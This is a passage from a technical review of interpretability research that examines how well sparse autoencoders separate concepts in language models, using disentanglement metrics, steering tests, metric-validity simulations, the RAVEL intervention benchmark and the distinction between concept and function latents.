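*Informativeness* is the classifier's accuracy, and *explicitness* is high if a very simple classifier is enough. All four measures are useful because a high score on some doesn't guarantee a high score on the others. For example, a code that holds only the sum and difference of two variables scores high on informativeness and explicitness, but every importance is 0.5, so disentanglement and completeness are both zero.

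Completeness is hard to compare between SAEs of different widths. If we add 4,085 unused latents to the table, the completeness of tense rises from 0.04 to 0.72, although its importance is still spread over the same ten latents. A low score in a wide SAE therefore means that a concept's importance is spread over far more than ten latents.

### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with four labels each: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could raise the correlation between "positive" and "science" in the training data from 0 to 1 by including more positive science sentences. The concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test data.

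They trained ReLU, TopK and SpADE SAEs on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. On the final layers, they trained sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from differences between activations. SpADE activates latents according to the distance between the activation and learned points, so it can pick out less regular regions. For comparison, they used linear probes, the models' own neurons, randomly initialised SAEs and public SAEs trained on ordinary text. The probes were nearly perfect on their own concepts and at chance on the others, so the models represented all four concepts linearly.

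To compute MCC, they treated each of the 11 concept values as a yes-or-no label. For each label, they chose the latent that correlated most with it in the training data, then measured that correlation on the test sentences. The probes remained ahead until the training correlation reached about 0.9. TopK SAEs and SSAEs also did well. The public SAEs did about as well as those trained on the generated sentences.

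The SSAE's MCC stayed level even when "positive" and "science" were perfectly correlated, but this is not evidence that the SSAE separated the two concepts. Mueller and colleagues say the SSAE's theory predicts the result, but the theorem behind SSAEs requires each concept to change sometimes without the other, which never happens here. The two labels are also identical in the training data, so the procedure has to choose the same latent for both. On test data where the labels are uncorrelated, one latent's correlations with the two can't average more than 0.71.

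On DCI-ES, all the SAE designs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low on completeness. Most latents were informative about only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents. When probes were restricted to a small number of latents, their performance usually levelled off at about ten. Importance can still be spread over many more latents than that, because a classifier can divide it among redundant latents even if any ten of them would be enough.

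Splitting alone can produce a low MCC. Suppose a quarter of the sentences are about science, and ten latents each respond to a different tenth of those science sentences. Together the latents identify the science sentences perfectly, but each latent has a correlation of only 0.28 with the science label.

Mueller and colleagues attribute the low completeness to splitting, but the ReLU SAEs may have spread concepts over many latents simply because their codes were hardly sparse. About half of the ReLU SAEs' latents were active on a typical input, compared with 2.4% or less for the TopK SAEs, and probes on the ReLU codes were still improving with 50 latents.

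### Does steering change only one concept?

Mueller and colleagues expected selective steering because the disentanglement scores were high. For each concept value, they took the latent most correlated with it and set that latent to five times its maximum in the training data. They added back the SAE's original reconstruction error so that only the steering could change the result. A probe on the final layer then measured the change in the log odds of every concept value.

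Let $S_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ when they steer the latent for value $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|}$$

where the sums cover only the values of other concepts. Selectivity is high if the "science" latent has little effect on tense, voice and sentiment. Independence is high if the latents for tense, voice and sentiment have little effect on "science". A selectivity of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. A latent that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the concept. These are the mean scores:

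| SAE | Training correlation | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

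At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects total more than three times the intended effect. This somewhat overstates the problem, because a push from present to past tense counts as two effects, one for each tense. The side effects are still large, though some latents did much better than average, with selectivity as high as 1.29. A higher correlation in the training data didn't consistently make the scores worse, so correlation can't be the main cause.

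Arad and colleagues had found that the latents that detect a concept may not be the ones that control it, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the test with latents chosen by their estimated effect on the final-layer probe. These latents had larger effects but were slightly less selective.

One possible explanation is that DCI-ES uses only the latents' values, whereas steering also uses their atoms. Shuffling the atoms would leave every DCI-ES score unchanged, and it barely changed the probing results in Chanin's audit of SAEBench. A latent could therefore detect science accurately while its atom pointed partly towards positive sentiment. Setting a latent to five times its maximum could also push the model into states that no text produces. Or the model itself may connect the concepts, for example by assigning a higher probability to passive sentences in scientific writing, in which case steering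 with even a correct feature would have side effects.

### Additive effects are not selective effects

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents together and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. They call two latents *disjoint* if their effects add without interacting. For "science" and "positive", the sum predicted the joint effect with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE in the table.

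This may seem to conflict with the low selectivity, but the two properties are different. Suppose steering has these effects on the log odds:

| Latents steered | Science | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| "Science" latent | +3 | +2 |
| "Positive" latent | +1 | +4 |
| Both | +4 | +6 |

The effects add perfectly, yet each latent changes both concepts. Additivity means that the effects follow a linear map from latents to concepts, while selectivity also requires that map to be diagonal. The same distinction separates recovering variables up to a linear map from recovering them up to order and scale.

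Additivity still lets us combine interventions to change one concept while holding another fixed. In the example, raising the "science" latent by 0.4 units and lowering the "positive" latent by 0.2 units raises science by 1 and leaves sentiment unchanged. But finding such a combination requires labels for every concept we want to hold fixed.

For SSAEs, the near-perfect additivity may come from the experimental setup rather than the language model. Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, which is also where the probe measures the effects. If both use the same vector, the effects have to add, because the decoder and the probe are both linear. For the other SAEs, half of the language model lies between the steering and the measurement, so the result is evidence that interactions between latents don't explain the side effects.

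### When the measures are valid

*Who Guards the Guardians?*, which shares three researchers with the steering study, examines the measures themselves. It reports that 25 of 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning published between 2020 and 2025 used MCC, nine used $R^2$ and two used DCI. The team tested these measures on codes constructed directly from known factors instead of learned by a network, so any misleading score had to come from the measure.

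Correlated factors inflate MCC. Suppose two latents mix two factors of equal variance, with $z_1 = u_1 + 0.5u_2$ and $z_2 = 0.5u_1 + u_2$. If the factors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}}$$

This score is 0.89 when $\rho = 0$ and 0.99 when $\rho = 0.9$, although the mixing is the same. DCI's disentanglement score falls close to zero for even moderate mixing, which is the opposite fault. $R^2$ stays stable.

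Having more latents than factors can also raise the scores of a mixed code. With two independent factors, latents that encode their sum and difference have an MCC of 0.71. If 20 latents mix the factors in different proportions, with directions nine degrees apart, each factor's axis has a latent within 4.5 degrees of it. MCC is then at least 0.997, even though nearly all the latents are mixtures. In the paper's simulations, disentanglement for a linearly mixed code rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten.

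The measures can also understate how well a code captures the factors. When each factor was spread over its own group of latents, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although each group still determined its factor exactly. $R^2$ fell sharply for a code that combined nonlinear copies of single factors with nonlinear mixtures. All three measures remained stable only for simple duplicates. The table summarises when each measure is valid.

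| Setting | MCC | DCI disentanglement | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many latents as factors, factors independent | Valid | Valid | Valid for recovery up to a linear map |
| Correlated factors | Too high for mixed latents | Near zero for moderate mixing | Stable |
| Fewer latents than factors | Can be 1 with only one factor recovered | Can also miss lost factors | Falls when independent factors are lost |
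| More latents than factors | Too high or too low | Too high for linear mixtures | Too low for some nonlinear codes |
| Random code, few samples | High | Moderately high | Near zero |

The result in the last row comes from chance matches among many random latents. The paper derives a rough lower bound of $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ on the expected MCC of a random code with $m$ latents and $n$ samples, and reports an observed score of 0.83 when $m/n = 0.5$. It therefore advises against trusting MCC when $m/n$ exceeds 0.1.

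That rule is too strict for SAEs, because the formula depends on the logarithm of $m$, not on the ratio $m/n$. The paper's minimum of 0.48 for $m/n = 0.5$ corresponds to ten latents and 20 samples. With 4,096 latents and 8,192 samples, the ratio is the same but the formula gives only 0.05. The paper's other advice, to report the score of a random code of the same size, is sound for any SAE.

### Rereading the scores on generated sentences

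Some of these faults don't affect the study of generated sentences. The concepts are uncorrelated in its test data, so correlation can't inflate the final MCC. Chance matches aren't a problem either, because Mueller and colleagues chose latents on one set of sentences and scored them on another. The SAEs' high informativeness also shows that they hadn't lost the concepts.

The high disentanglement scores are harder to trust because the SAEs have far more latents than there are labelled concepts. But the extra latents can't fully explain the scores, since the models' own neurons also greatly outnumber the concepts and scored lower.

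More fundamentally, the score can detect mixing only between labelled concepts. A latent that responds to both science and words beginning with "c" would count as perfectly disentangled, because first letters have no label. The result therefore shows that most latents don't mix these four concepts, which is much weaker than showing that each latent represents a single feature. The low MCC is also ambiguous, because either splitting or mixing would lower it.

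*Who Guards the Guardians?* constructs codes only from continuous factors, while tense and domain are discrete, so its simulations don't show how large the errors are here. The steering results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on MCC or DCI, except in using correlation to choose latents, although they too depend on a probe to measure the output.

### Changing Paris's continent but not its language

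The steering scores cover only SAEs, so they don't show whether any method could have separated the concepts. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already run an intervention test that included supervised methods. Their benchmark, *RAVEL*, covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with several attributes for each. For example, it lists the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities.

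The test uses an *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of one activation with the corresponding part from another input. Suppose a method claims to have found the part that represents a city's continent:

1. Give the model a prompt that asks for the continent of Paris.
2. Replace the "continent" part of the activation with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
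3. Make the same replacement in a prompt that asks which language people in Paris speak. The answer should still be "French".

The *cause* score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the new value. The *isolation* score is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values. The overall score is the average of the two. Using values from real sentences avoids the extreme activations that steering can produce.

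Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama2-7B, using either new prompt templates or cities and other entities that were absent from training. The SAE had 16,384 latents, and a sparse classifier chose which latents to exchange. The best method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), learns a subspace by training directly on both goals of the test.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
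|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

As a further baseline for these averages, an intervention that changed nothing would average about 50%, with an isolation score of about 100% and a cause score near zero. The SAE did slightly worse than that. Imperfect reconstruction may partly explain this, because the other methods in the comparison can translate activations back without loss. SAEBench's later version of the test also uses training on interventions to help choose the latents. On that version, the SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma scored 0.72. The models differ, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from choosing latents better.

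Even supervised methods couldn't separate every pair of attributes. All five had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Language and continent were much easier to separate. Huang and colleagues suggest that such failures can reveal how the model organises its knowledge. If the model derives a city's language from its country, changing the country should change the language, and a method that prevented this would misrepresent the model. The side effects in the steering study could likewise come from the language model as well as the SAE.

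MDAS also did well with subspaces of about 160 of the 4,096 available dimensions, or roughly 4%. An attribute such as "country" has many possible values, so it may need a whole subspace, and no single latent could represent it fully.

### Latents for concepts and latents for functions

These tests assume that a latent has roughly the same effect wherever it is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption on three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. It uses two terms from programming. A *value-like* latent carries fixed information, such as the country a city is in. A *pointer-like* latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase.

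Hoang and colleagues used RAVEL's questions about cities and countries to find value-like latents. This selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, almost a fifth of the dictionary, and 2,828 in the TopK SAE. They found candidate pointer-like latents using prompts that required copying, sorting words into groups defined in the prompt, applying rules about invented categories, or translating. A latent qualified if it was active in at least 90% of the examples for a task, across many different prompts. Only between 4 and 78 latents qualified for each task and SAE, and none was among the value-like latents.

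Removing a small group of nine latents from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on the word-grouping task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was much smaller in some cases, such as copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy fell only to 95.7%.

Hoang and colleagues then removed one latent at a time in many contexts and recorded the change in the model's score for every possible next token. If $v_i$ is the direction of that change in context $i$, scaled to length 1, the consistency of a latent over $n$ contexts is

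$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne k} v_i^\top v_k$$

This score is 1 if removing the latent always pushes the output in the same direction. Few latents scored close to 1. The effects of value-like latents more often stayed within a few dimensions, but usually more than one. The effects of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered.

A latent can perform the same function in every prompt even though its effects on the output vary. If a copying latent helps the model repeat "enlarged" in one prompt and "apple" in another, removing it will lower the score of "enlarged" in the first and "apple" in the second. These two changes may be nearly perpendicular, so $C$ would be close to zero. The latent would also correlate poorly with labels such as tense or domain, and the effect of steering it would depend on the prompt. The measures in this section could therefore make a correctly recovered function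 look like a failure to recover a concept.

The contrast between the two kinds of latent partly reflects the choice of tasks, because each copying prompt was designed to have a different answer. A more direct test of a copying latent would compare the effect of removing it on each prompt with that prompt's answer. If removal consistently lowered the score of the word the model should copy, the latent would have a stable role even though the direction of its effect on the output varied between prompts.
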